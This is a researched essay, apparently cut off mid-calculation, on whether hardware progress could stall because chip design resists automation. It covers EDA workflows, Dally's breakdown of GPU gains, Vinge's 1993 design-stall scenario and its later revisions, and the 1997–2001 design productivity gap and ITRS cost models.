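# Could hardware progress stall because chip design cannot be automated?

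## How chips are designed, made and improved

Progress in computer hardware could end in a design stall, in which computers become very powerful and then stop improving because people cannot automate enough of the work of designing the next ones. Physics, money and demand would still allow further progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described such an ending in 1993. How plausible this is depends on how much of a chip designer's work software can take over, and on how much hardware progress comes from design.

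A chip is a piece of silicon with tiny electrical switches, called transistors, connected by metal wires. Modern chips have billions of transistors, far too many for anyone to draw by hand. Engineers instead describe what the chip should do, and a long series of programs turns the description into the shapes that a factory prints on the silicon. These programs are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of them.

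### From specification to code

The first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google built to run neural networks in its data centres, is a useful example of how a chip is designed. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains many of the decisions behind it. In 2013 Google's engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to keep up. They aimed for a chip with ten times the cost-performance of a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for neural networks. A specification like this states what the chip must do and within what limits of speed, power and cost. People write the specification, and no EDA tool works out which chip a company needs.

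The next step is to choose the architecture, which means deciding which large parts the chip has, how big they are and how data moves between them. Google's architects gave the TPU a grid of 65,536 small multipliers and 28 megabytes of memory, and left out the caches and look-ahead circuits of a general-purpose processor. Software models can estimate how fast each candidate architecture would run, but the architects think up the candidates. Google's team left out support for sparse networks, in which many of the numbers are zero, because adding it would have delayed the chip. The factory could have made the extra circuits, but the team didn't have enough time to design them.

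Engineers then write the architecture as register-transfer level (RTL) code. A chip keeps time with a clock, a signal that ticks 700 million times a second in the first TPU, and RTL code specifies what data moves where on each tick. It looks like a computer program, except that the circuits it describes all work at once. To save labour, design teams buy or reuse finished blocks for common functions. They wrote nearly all the rest by hand until language models began to draft parts of it. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the big EDA companies now sell such drafting tools.

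### Checking the design

Verification means checking before manufacture that a design does what its specification says. The basic method is simulation, for which engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated copy of the chip and compares the outputs with the right answers. No team can try every input. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years. Formal verification tools can prove mathematically that some properties hold for every input without trying each one.

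Teams also load the design into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry users can reconfigure, so they can run real software on the design before the factory makes the chip. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes how five European universities teach students the whole process from specification to working silicon. The courses include an FPGA stage because blocks that pass their own simulations may still not work together as a chip.

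Software runs the simulations, searches for proofs and measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Engineers choose what to test, trace the causes of failures and judge when they have tested enough, which takes much of their time. Among the 604 participants in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. Siemens EDA sells verification tools, so it has an interest in the subject. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts verification at over half of total spending, but it comes from Verkor, a chip-design startup, and cites no data for the figure.

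### From code to silicon

Software does most of the next step, logic synthesis, which turns RTL code into logic gates. A gate is a circuit of a few transistors that computes something simple, such as whether both of its inputs are on. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes three stages. The program first rewrites the code as a network of elementary operations. It then shortens the longest chains in the network, because a signal has to get through the longest chain before the next tick of the clock. Finally, it matches pieces of the network to a library of ready-made gates from the factory. The output is a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Another program can check that the netlist still does what the RTL code described. Engineers write the constraints, such as the target clock speed, then read the reports and decide whether to accept the result or change something and run the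 tool again.

Physical design turns the netlist into a layout:

1. Floorplanning arranges the large blocks on the silicon.
2. Placement gives every gate an exact position, keeping wires short and avoiding crowded spots.
3. Clock tree synthesis builds the branching wires that carry the clock signal to all parts of the chip in step.
4. Routing draws the remaining wires in layers of metal.

Programs place the gates and route the wires, which no human team could do for a billion transistors. However, they do not find the best layout. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011) pointed out that the underlying optimisation problems are intractable, meaning that the time needed to find the best answer becomes impractically long as the chip gets larger. The tools therefore rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give good answers. A faster layout may also be larger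 or use more power, so engineers have to decide how to trade speed, size and power against each other.

As a result, engineers often repeat placement and routing many times, as *VeriLoC* (2025) notes. If a signal arrives too late, they may move a block, loosen a constraint or sometimes rewrite the RTL code. Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of the job, since it undoes finished work and can introduce new bugs. Layout can also influence the architecture from the start. Google's team chose the size of the TPU's main memory buffer partly so that it would line up with the multiplier grid on the silicon.

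Before release, the layout must pass a final set of checks called sign-off. Programs test whether the layout obeys the factory's rules, such as those on wire spacing, whether it matches the netlist, and whether every signal arrives on time. If the team then decides the chip is ready, it sends the finished layout to be manufactured, a step called tape-out. Krishna and colleagues estimate that one tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months in all. These are again a startup's round figures. A smaller project can move faster. Google designed, verified, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months.

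The factory uses the layout to make masks, which act as stencils for light, and then uses the masks to print the circuit on silicon layer by layer. According to ITRS, manufacturing took weeks, with low uncertainty, while design and verification took months or years, with high uncertainty.

When the first chips come back, engineers power them up, run software on them and look for faults, a stage called bring-up. If they find a serious fault, they have to correct the design, pay for new masks and wait for the factory again. This is the usual outcome. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026), only 5% of the respondents who worked on custom chips reported success with their first chips, down from 14.4% in 2024. The company's analysts do not claim to know why the figure fell, but *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) suggests that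 more of the risk now lies in the interactions between parts. A product can fail when its hardware, software and power supply first run together under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every test passes.

### Where better hardware comes from

Chips improve through advances in process technology as well as design. Process technology consists of the materials, machines and recipes that factories use to make chips. Each generation is called a process node and has a name such as "3 nanometres", which is more a label than a measurement. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Bill Dally, chief scientist of the GPU maker NVIDIA, noted that the step from "28" to "4" nanometres suggests a sevenfold shrink, but the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold.

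Two old rules, Moore's law and Dennard scaling, describe what process technology used to deliver. Moore's law is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is an industry trend, not a law of physics, and it covers only the number of transistors. Dennard scaling says that power per unit area stays constant as transistors shrink. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) traces it to a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard of IBM and co-authors. Suppose a new process shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor *k*. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the number of switches per second. *C* and *V* each fall by a factor *k*, while *f* can rise by *k*, so power falls by *k* × *k*²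 ÷ *k* = *k*². The transistor's area also falls by *k*², so the power per square millimetre stays constant. With *k* = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and runs no hotter. Dennard scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s, although transistor counts kept rising.

Architecture and circuit design can improve a chip even when the manufacturing process stays the same. Google's fourth-generation TPU and NVIDIA's A100 both use 7-nanometre technology and went into service in 2020. Google's engineers compared them in *TPU v4* (2023) by training two neural networks. On the language model BERT, the TPU was 1.15 times as fast as the same number of A100s, and the A100 used 1.93 times as much power. On the image model ResNet, the TPU was 1.67 times as fast and the A100 used 1.33 times as much power. Multiplying the speed and power ratios gives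 the TPU about 2.2 times the performance per watt on both models. This figure is approximate because Google was testing its own product and measured speed on about 4,000 chips but power on only 64.

The engineers' tentative explanation is the chips' design. The TPU has 160 megabytes of one type of on-chip memory against the A100's 40, which lets it move data to and from outside memory in larger, more efficient blocks. Its multiplier grid also uses each number it loads 128 times, while the A100's smaller multiplier arrays use theirs four times. The range across all kinds of chip is far wider. ITRS estimated that operations per milliwatt differ by a factor of about 10,000 between general-purpose programmable chips and fully custom circuits.

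Better packaging and memory can also improve a chip's performance. A package is the housing that connects a piece of silicon, or die, to the rest of the computer. Engineers can join several dies in one package, in effect making a larger chip than a factory could print in one piece, and can place stacks of fast memory beside the processor. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) describes both techniques as ways to gain performance when process technology alone is not enough. Faster memory helps because multipliers sit idle until data arrives. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the first TPU would have run three times as fast with the type of memory that its GPU rival used.

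Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, estimated how much each source contributed to NVIDIA's own GPUs, whose peak speed at running neural networks rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years:

| Source of the gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | 4-bit numbers replaced 32-bit ones |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | One instruction starts a whole matrix multiplication |
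| Process technology | 3 | 28 nanometres to 4 nanometres |
| Sparsity | 2 | The chip skips some multiplications by zero |
| Silicon area | 2 | Two dies share one package |

The factors multiply to 4,800. Number formats, instructions and sparsity are part of architecture, and together they account for a factor of 800. Shorter numbers help so much because the work of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, as in long multiplication on paper. Complex instructions save energy that earlier GPUs used to prepare for each operation. By Dally's figures, fetching an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules and a single multiply-and-add uses only 1.5, so doing 128 operations per instruction saves energy.

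The split is less clean than the table suggests, because the new matrix circuits needed room that smaller transistors provided. The total also counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. That is reasonable for neural networks, which tolerate low-precision numbers, but a weather simulation would have gained much less.

The last source is the number of chips. The computation used to train a leading AI model grew about ten million times between 2012 and 2024. Dally attributes a factor of 5,000 to improvements in the individual GPU, which leaves a factor of 2,000 for running more GPUs in parallel. Recent sales also reflect both better chips and more of them. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips companies buy each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows 49% a year. Spending must therefore be growing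 by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports that shipments of Google's TPUs by its supplier Broadcom rose about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became only about 1.2 times as powerful.

A stall in chip design would affect some of these sources more than others. A new process node brings little until someone designs chips for it, but factories can make more copies of an existing chip without a new design. The world's computing power could therefore keep growing as long as factories expanded, even if individual chips stopped improving.

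## Vinge's 1993 scenario of a halt in hardware progress

Vinge (1993), who taught at San Diego State University, described the halt in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. The paper's main prediction was instead that within thirty years people would be able to create intelligence greater than their own. He called this event the singularity because old models of the world would stop working once it happened. He expected the new intelligences to create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale, in a runaway process that people could not control.

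Vinge saw four routes to the singularity. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on how steadily hardware had improved for decades. He thought human-level AI was unlikely until computers matched the power of the brain, and he expected programmers to need substantially more power than that because they would probably make many false starts. If hardware stopped improving too early, the singularity might never come, and Vinge describes in one paragraph of the paper how that could happen.

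### What Vinge wrote

Vinge begins the paragraph with two philosophical arguments against thinking machines. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human understanding involves something no computer program can reproduce. The philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, however well the program imitates it.

Vinge then turned to how much computing a brain does. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted that a mind could exist in something other than a brain, but they disagreed about the hardware it would take:

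- A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain.
- The majority agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match it in 10 to 40 years.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude, or ten billion times, too weak.

If computer power doubled every two years, a factor of 1,000 would take 20 years and a factor of ten billion about 66.

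Vinge thought there might never be a singularity if the ten-billion figure was right, or if Penrose or Searle was. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work" behind the hardware trend. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a magazine version from later that year, simplified the cause to an inability to automate the design work needed for further improvements.

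Vinge mentioned no physical limit, shortage of money or lack of buyers, so the scenario is a design stall. He did not say whether "design work" meant only chips or also the factories and processes that make them, or why the trend would level off in the early 2000s. He clearly did not expect design automation to fail altogether, since elsewhere in the paper he noted that computer-aided design and manufacturing already spared people most low-level drudgery. In his scenario, software does the routine design work, but people cannot automate the rest.

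The result would be some very powerful hardware that nobody could improve. Vinge wrote that digital signal processing, which handles sound, images and radio signals, might become so good that digital operations would look analog, or smooth and continuous. But nothing would ever "wake up", and there would be no runaway. He thought people would probably see the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

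### Stent's golden age

The idea of the golden age comes from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, who published *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* in 1969. Dickerson and Delbruck set out his reasoning in a pair of reviews, *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Stent thought that people who grow up with economic insecurity develop a strong drive to control the world around them, and that this drive produces progress. Progress then makes life secure, and secure societies raise children who lack the drive, so progress ends itself. Stent also thought that chemistry and biology were running out of deep problems and that physics was becoming too expensive. He expected a few ambitious people to keep the economy going while everyone else enjoyed their leisure.

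The halt in Vinge's scenario has a different cause from the one Stent forecast. People may still want better computers, but they cannot design them. The development of transhuman intelligence is an exception to both forecasts, and Vinge pointed out that Stent himself said it would be enough to overturn his projections.

Dickerson, a chemist, objected that Stent had overlooked the invention of farming. Farming technology changed little for about ten thousand years after its first successes, but the surplus food freed other people to become craftsmen and eventually to build cities and develop writing. The same objection applies to Vinge's last step, from hardware levelling off to progress ending. Vinge argued only for the levelling off. Even if it happened, people could keep finding new uses for the hardware, and other technologies could keep improving.

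### Good's loop and the hidden premise

Vinge took the idea of a runaway from the statistician I. J. Good, whom he quoted at length. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". How fast this loop would run depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which the growth models discussed later address.

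Vinge's halt is what happens if this loop never starts. He did not set out his argument in steps, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Each generation of hardware takes more design work than the one before.
2. People cannot do all the extra work themselves, so hardware keeps improving only if machines do a growing share of it.
3. Machines can do the routine part, but the rest takes general intelligence, the human ability to deal with unfamiliar problems of many kinds.
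4. Machines lack general intelligence, either because their hardware is far too weak or because no computer can have it.
5. Automation therefore stops short, and hardware levels off.
6. Machines never become powerful enough for general intelligence, so there is no runaway.

Vinge never stated the premise in step 3, but his conclusion does not follow without it. If brains are ten billion times as powerful as computers, that is a good reason to expect no thinking machines for a long time. But unless designing better chips takes a thinking machine, it is no reason to expect chips to stop improving.

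Steps 1 and 2 also show why automating the routine work would not be enough. Suppose machine time costs almost nothing, so only the engineers' share of the work limits a project. If machines do 90% of the work, a team can complete ten times as much as it could by hand. If designs then require ten times more work, machines must do 99% of it for the same team to keep up, and 99.9% after another tenfold increase. As long as designs keep growing and teams do not, any work that machines cannot do will eventually limit how quickly designs can be finished.

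The link between Vinge's conditions and his conclusion is weaker than he made it seem. If progress had stalled in the early 2000s, the ten-billion figure would have mattered little. At one doubling every two years, computers would have become only about 32 times as powerful between 1992 and 2002, which would have left them short of the brain on most of the workshop's estimates, including the estimate that the gap was 1,000. The outcome depends on whether design becomes too complex before computers are powerful enough to take it over, and the size of the gap affects only how long they need to become that powerful.

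Searle's argument also does little to show that chip design cannot be automated. It concerns whether a machine understands what it is doing, and Searle allowed that a program could give all the right answers without understanding anything. A chip works equally well whether or not its designer understood it. Penrose's argument is more relevant, because if some human insight is beyond any computer, some design work might be too. However, Vinge did not think such objections were final. In a talk quoted in *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by the writer Damien Broderick, he treated the problem as one of research and development that might take extra decades.

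### Does chip design need general intelligence?

By 1993 there was already evidence that automating chip design might not require general intelligence. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools, such as placement programs, were doing design work that no team could do by hand, and they were not generally intelligent. Vinge noted in his 1993 paper that chess programs could beat almost all human players. Chess had once seemed to need general intelligence, but a narrow program turned out to be enough. If the same is true of most chip design, hardware can keep improving without either a halt or a runaway.

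In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a collection of comments on Vinge's idea. In his own comment, Hanson observed that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because design tasks had become harder at the same time. On this view, better tools had been just about enough to keep hardware improving at its old pace, with no runaway acceleration and no sign of a halt.

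Hanson also doubted that complexity could stop progress at all, because groups already managed systems that none of their members could manage alone. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress will stop when chips become too complicated for one person to understand, but it is less convincing as a reply to Vinge. Large teams are expensive and spend much of their time coordinating, so a chip that a team is able to design could still take too long or cost too much to be worth designing.

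Alexander Chislenko, another participant, made a point that supports the hidden premise. If researchers could simulate a small insect and then got computers a million times as powerful, they would only have many very fast simulated insects. To get something better, they would need better design methods, which would have to come from slow humans or from automated evolution. He expected evolution to be too slow or too risky for many purposes, such as control software for spaceships and nuclear power plants.

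The premise is more plausible for some parts of chip design than for others. Routing wires is a well-defined problem, and a program can check the result. Choosing an architecture or deciding what to test involves judging what customers will want and what could go wrong. People still did nearly all of the architectural and test-planning work in 1993, so the success of placement and routing programs did not show whether narrow tools could do it.

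General intelligence might still arrive after hardware stops improving. Computers might already be powerful enough by then, and programmers would only need to find the right software. Factories could also keep making existing chips. Vinge mentioned a human-equivalent machine that runs on weak hardware and thinks very slowly, but he considered it far-fetched. Two of his other routes to the singularity, large networks and improvements to the human brain, might continue without faster chips.

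By Good's reasoning, a generally intelligent machine could then take over chip design, and the halt would end. The halt would continue only if the machine was too slow or expensive to compete with human engineers, or if something other than design was holding hardware back. A design stall could therefore last only years or decades, whereas Vinge described it as permanent.

Anders Sandberg, who also took part in the discussion, questioned whether hardware progress would simply level off. He imagined components a few atoms wide arriving ten years later than the industry had planned. Companies might lower their expectations and write more efficient software, or they might stop trying to make single processors faster and use many in parallel. One measure of performance could then flatten while others kept rising, so a forecast that "performance curves" will level off is hard to check unless it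 specifies which curves.

### How the cause moved from design to software

In 1998 Vinge still held something close to his 1993 view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that nanotechnology, by which he meant building almost anything from individual molecules, would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence. Vinge agreed and added that tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off, as in Stent's golden age. Bostrom's claim was milder, since he expected very fast progress by ordinary standards, with difficult design problems delaying the results by several years.

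In the same set of replies, however, Vinge said that a different barrier now seemed most likely to him. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It says that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, *E*, is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

*E* = *k* log *H*, where *k* is a constant.

Each doubling of *H* then adds the same amount to *E*. If hardware doubles every two years, its power grows exponentially, but the best possible software improves only in equal steps. A thousandfold improvement in hardware, which is ten doublings, brings just ten of these steps. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had not said how anyone could measure the effectiveness of software.

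If the law did hold, it would hinder chip design, because EDA tools are software. They would improve in equal steps while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and engineers would have to make up the difference. Limits on software could therefore cause the design stall that Vinge described in 1993. They could also prevent a singularity even if hardware kept improving, and that possibility became more important to Vinge.

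Vinge added notes to his essay in 2003, and an anthology later reprinted both as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). In the notes, he admitted that his paragraph on the halt had missed the strongest argument against a singularity. Even with powerful enough hardware, people might be unable to organise the parts into something superhuman, because their methods would not be good enough for the larger and larger software projects they attempted.

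Vinge worked this into a full scenario in an April 2005 talk to USENIX, an association of computer-systems specialists. In the scenario, which he called "Legacy Software Forever" (Vinge 2005), hardware follows an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off. He suggested this might happen because hardware engineers ran out of inventiveness or because programmers could not manage complexity above a certain limit. Either way, research in physics and materials science would eventually flounder, and hardware progress with it. Programmers would spend their time digging through old code or reinventing it. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years after such a levelling-off.

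Vinge gave another version of this scenario in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation. In his "Age of Failed Dreams", companies and governments start ambitious software projects to exploit the latest hardware, then have to abandon them because they fail so badly. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), lists the FBI, the tax authorities and air traffic control as places where this had already happened. After such failures, customers see no reason to buy more advanced hardware, so manufacturers slow down their improvements. Moore's law fails, although there may be no obvious physical barrier. Finally, materials research stagnates too, partly because scientists are not getting the new computers they need for it.

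| | 1993 | April 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | People cannot automate complex design work | Engineers run out of ideas, or programmers cannot manage complexity | Large software projects fail |
| How hardware stops | Nobody can design the next generation | Physics and materials research flounders | Customers stop demanding better hardware |
| What does best | Signal processing | Memory, signal processing and consumer electronics | Data storage and other regular structures |
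| Design stall? | Yes | Possibly | No |

In the 2007 version, engineers could still design better chips if anyone wanted to pay for them, so it is not a design stall. Better EDA tools could end the halt in the 1993 scenario, but ending the 2007 one would require software that makes good use of the hardware.

The 2007 story explains less convincingly why hardware progress would stop. It requires software to fail in nearly every important use of computers. If even one large industry can use fairly simple programs to turn more computing power into better products, chip makers will have a reason to keep improving their chips. Voice search alone gave Google enough reason to build its first TPU. The story is also hard to reconcile with Vinge's 1993 claim that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that competitors will always pursue it.

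Simple, regular structures would stagnate last. Vinge did not explain why, but it is probably because they need little design work for their size. A memory chip consists mostly of one small cell, repeated billions of times. Once engineers have designed the cell and the circuits around it, they can add more copies without much extra effort. A processor has many different parts that have to work together. If design limits hardware progress, memory should therefore keep improving for longer than processors. A physical limit on how small transistors can be would not give memory the same advantage.

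### The symptoms Vinge named

Vinge thought of these scenarios as ways to work out what people should watch for. Between 1993 and 2007 he named the following symptoms of a future without a singularity:

- Hardware performance levels off (1993).
- Large software projects fail, in more and more spectacular ways (1998, 2005 and 2007).
- Programming remains a branch of engineering, with deterministic methods (1998 and 2007).
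- Software becomes more bloated and brings less benefit (2005).
- The number of inventions that people could make but don't grows exponentially (2005). Vinge called this Edelson's law, after Steve Edelson.
- Demand for hardware falls behind Moore's law (2005 and 2007).
- Software is not good enough to support radical research on new hardware (2005).
- Large, fully automatic systems fail disastrously (2007). Vinge's example was a bug that sends a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same time.
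- Research in materials science stagnates (2005 and 2007).
- Simple, regular hardware keeps improving after other kinds have stopped (2005 and 2007).

The symptom closest to the 1993 scenario is inadequate software for hardware research, which Vinge (2005) included in a shorter list that September. Chip designers would notice that their tools could no longer handle their designs. Falling demand points to the 2007 scenario instead.

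Several of the other signs would be weak evidence of a coming halt. Vinge conceded in 1998 that some large projects would fail even on the way to a singularity. In 2007 he attributed Edelson's law to technology advancing too fast for human minds to keep up, so a growing number of missed inventions could be a sign of rapid progress as easily as of a halt.

Vinge thought programming methods were a better guide than project failures. He would expect a singularity if the builders of the most powerful systems began to use non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology. In 1998 he guessed that within ten or fifteen years, animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. His other signs of an approaching singularity included machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs, lasting technological unemployment, and no crippling shortage of scientists and engineers at the best research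 groups. The last sign bears directly on whether chip design could stall, because a shortage of engineers matters less when machines can do their work.

### How likely Vinge thought a halt was

Vinge never predicted a halt. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he said this range still seemed reasonable. In both of his 2005 talks and in 2007, he called the singularity the most likely outcome apart from disasters, though in September 2005 he also said it was "not at all a sure thing".

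During the email debate that followed Hanson's call for comments in September 1998, Vinge ranked several possible futures by likelihood. He considered a very sudden singularity, arising from large numbers of small networked devices, the most likely. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. He put this ahead of a singularity through closer links between people and computers. This failure scenario concerned software, and he gave no separate estimate for a halt that begins with hardware design.

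In Vinge's 1993 scenario, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) noted that the fastest computers had reached petaflops, or a million billion calculations a second, and that hardware still seemed to be improving as Moravec had projected. He kept his range of 2005 to 2030 for the Singularity.

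## The design productivity gap of 1997–2001 and why it did not stop progress

While Vinge was turning from chip design to software, chip companies began to worry about something close to his 1993 scenario. Factories were adding transistors to chips faster than design teams could use them, a difference engineers called the design productivity gap. If the gap had kept widening and nothing had made up for it, the result would have been a design stall, in which factories offered transistors that nobody could turn into useful circuits.

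### The warnings of 1997

The best-known warning came from SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers set up in 1987. In 1997 it estimated that manufacturing capability was growing about 40% a year and design capability only about 20%, according to *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013). Harry Foster was a verification specialist at Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA.

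Over ten years, growth of 40% a year gives a chip 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29 times as many transistors, while growth of 20% a year lets an engineer complete 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as much circuitry. Filling the chip on the same schedule then takes 29 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 4.7 times as many engineers, so a company that started with 100 needs about 470.

In 1997 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, gave different figures in a new edition of its planning document, *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. The roadmap put the growth of transistors per chip at 58% a year and that of designer productivity at 21%. Since 1.58 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.3, a leading-edge chip would need about 30% more designers every year. After ten years it would need 14 times as many, so the company with 100 engineers would need about 1,400. William Spencer of SEMATECH used almost the same figures, 60% and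 20%, in *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997).

All three sources agree about design but differ about manufacturing, probably because people quoted Moore's law at two rates. The 1999 edition of ITRS, the international successor to the SIA roadmap, described it as a doubling every 1.5 years (59% growth a year) to every two years (41%). Komatsu and Nomura (2005), in *R&D Trends of LSI Design Technology*, explain the 58% as a fourfold increase every three years, which is the faster rate. The models in the 1999 edition already used the slower rate, and the 40% in Foster's account in effect does too.

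SIA's design experts agreed that "a crisis is approaching", because teams of more than 250 to 300 people were becoming inefficient and hard to manage. They saw little substantial progress in design and test since the previous roadmap in 1994. Meanwhile, factories had gone from introducing a new process generation every three years to introducing one about every two. The experts wrote that unless design productivity rose significantly, the industry would become less able to use advances in manufacturing.

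Spencer listed design cost, team size and design time as major barriers to growth by the end of the century. He also warned that the whole industry would stall in the first decade of the 2000s, around the time Vinge had named. Unlike Vinge, he attributed the stall to companies having closed or shrunk the industrial laboratories behind most of the industry's inventions. Spencer did not take his forecasts too seriously, and his last prediction was that all the earlier ones were wrong.

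Even without any remedy, the gap would have slowed progress but not stopped it. If productivity grows by 20% a year, the amount of circuitry a team of constant size can design doubles every 3.8 years. That is much slower than Moore's law, but hardware would level off only if productivity growth fell close to zero. The calculation also assumes that every transistor on a chip needs its own share of design work, and much of what happened next involved finding ways to avoid that work.

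### The 2001 cost model

By 2001 the main worry was the cost of design, which *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* called "the greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap" (ITRS, 2001). A chip's masks and test equipment cost about $1 million, while its design routinely cost tens of millions. Companies had nevertheless invested far more in process technology than in design technology.

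The chapter includes a model of how design costs had changed. The research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated that in 1990, when engineers began to describe circuits in RTL code, a designer completed 4,000 gates a year. It then estimated how much each later change in method had added or would add:

| Year | Change | Gain | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL code | – | 4,000 |
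| 1993 | Design teams do their own placement and routing | 39% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers, who each handle many steps of the design | 64% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks, up to about 75,000 gates | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks, up to a million gates | 39% | 56,000 |
| 2001 | One set of tools from RTL code to finished layout | 64% | 91,000 |
| 2003 (forecast) | Software that organises verification | 38% | 125,000 |
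| 2005 (forecast) | Design at a level above RTL, covering hardware and software together | 60% | 200,000 |

ITRS used these figures to estimate the cost of designing a 3-million-gate chip for a handheld organiser. It assumed that an engineer cost about $182,000 in 1990, rising by 5% a year, and that each engineer's tools cost about $99,000, rising by 3.9% a year. By 2001 an engineer with tools cost about $460,000 a year. At 91,000 gates per engineer per year, the chip took 33 engineer-years and cost roughly $15 million. At the 1990 rate it would have taken 750 engineer-years and, by ITRS's estimate, cost $342 million. The five changes between 1993 and 2001 had therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 23.

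The model also shows that productivity grew unevenly. It rose by about 18% a year from 1990 to 1995, close to SIA's historical figure, but by 33% a year over the whole period from 1990 to 2001. Most of the difference came from the reuse of small blocks, since the other four changes alone would have given only 16% a year. An extrapolation from the first half of the 1990s would have missed this gain, the largest of the decade.

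These figures are rough. A Japanese working group estimated that a designer completed 360,000 gates of new logic a year in 1999, more than six times the Dataquest figure for the same year, so the trend within one set of estimates is more informative than the absolute numbers.

Design productivity growth of 33% a year was still slower than Moore's law. The effort needed to fill a chip would have kept rising by about 6% a year if transistor counts doubled every two years, and by about 19% if they doubled every 1.5 years. Companies could make up the difference with larger teams or with chips that needed less design work per transistor.

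### A chip that is almost all memory

ITRS examined the second possibility in another chapter, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition System Drivers* (2001). Its model estimates how much a team can put on a one-square-centimetre chip with ten person-years of work. In the model, a designer in 1999 completes 360,000 gates of new logic a year, or adds 720,000 gates of reused logic, which still has to be learned, connected and checked. Memory takes almost no effort because programs called memory compilers generate it from a few specifications.

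In 2001 the team had plenty of freedom in how it divided the chip. It could use 20% for memory, 18% for new logic and 62% for reused logic. If it used 80% for memory instead, it could design new logic for the remaining 20% in only five person-years.

ITRS then let productivity grow by 42% per process generation, a rate it called insufficient. With a new generation every three years, the result by 2016 was a chip with about 95% memory and only 5% logic, new or reused. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer:

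1. If 20% of the chip takes five person-years of new design in 2001, ten person-years fill 40%.
2. Five generations later, the same area holds 2⁵ = 32 times as many transistors.
3. Productivity has grown by a factor of 1.42⁵ ≈ 5.8, so each square millimetre takes 32 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 5.5 times the effort.
4. The team can now fill 40% ÷ 5.5 ≈ 7% of the chip with new logic.

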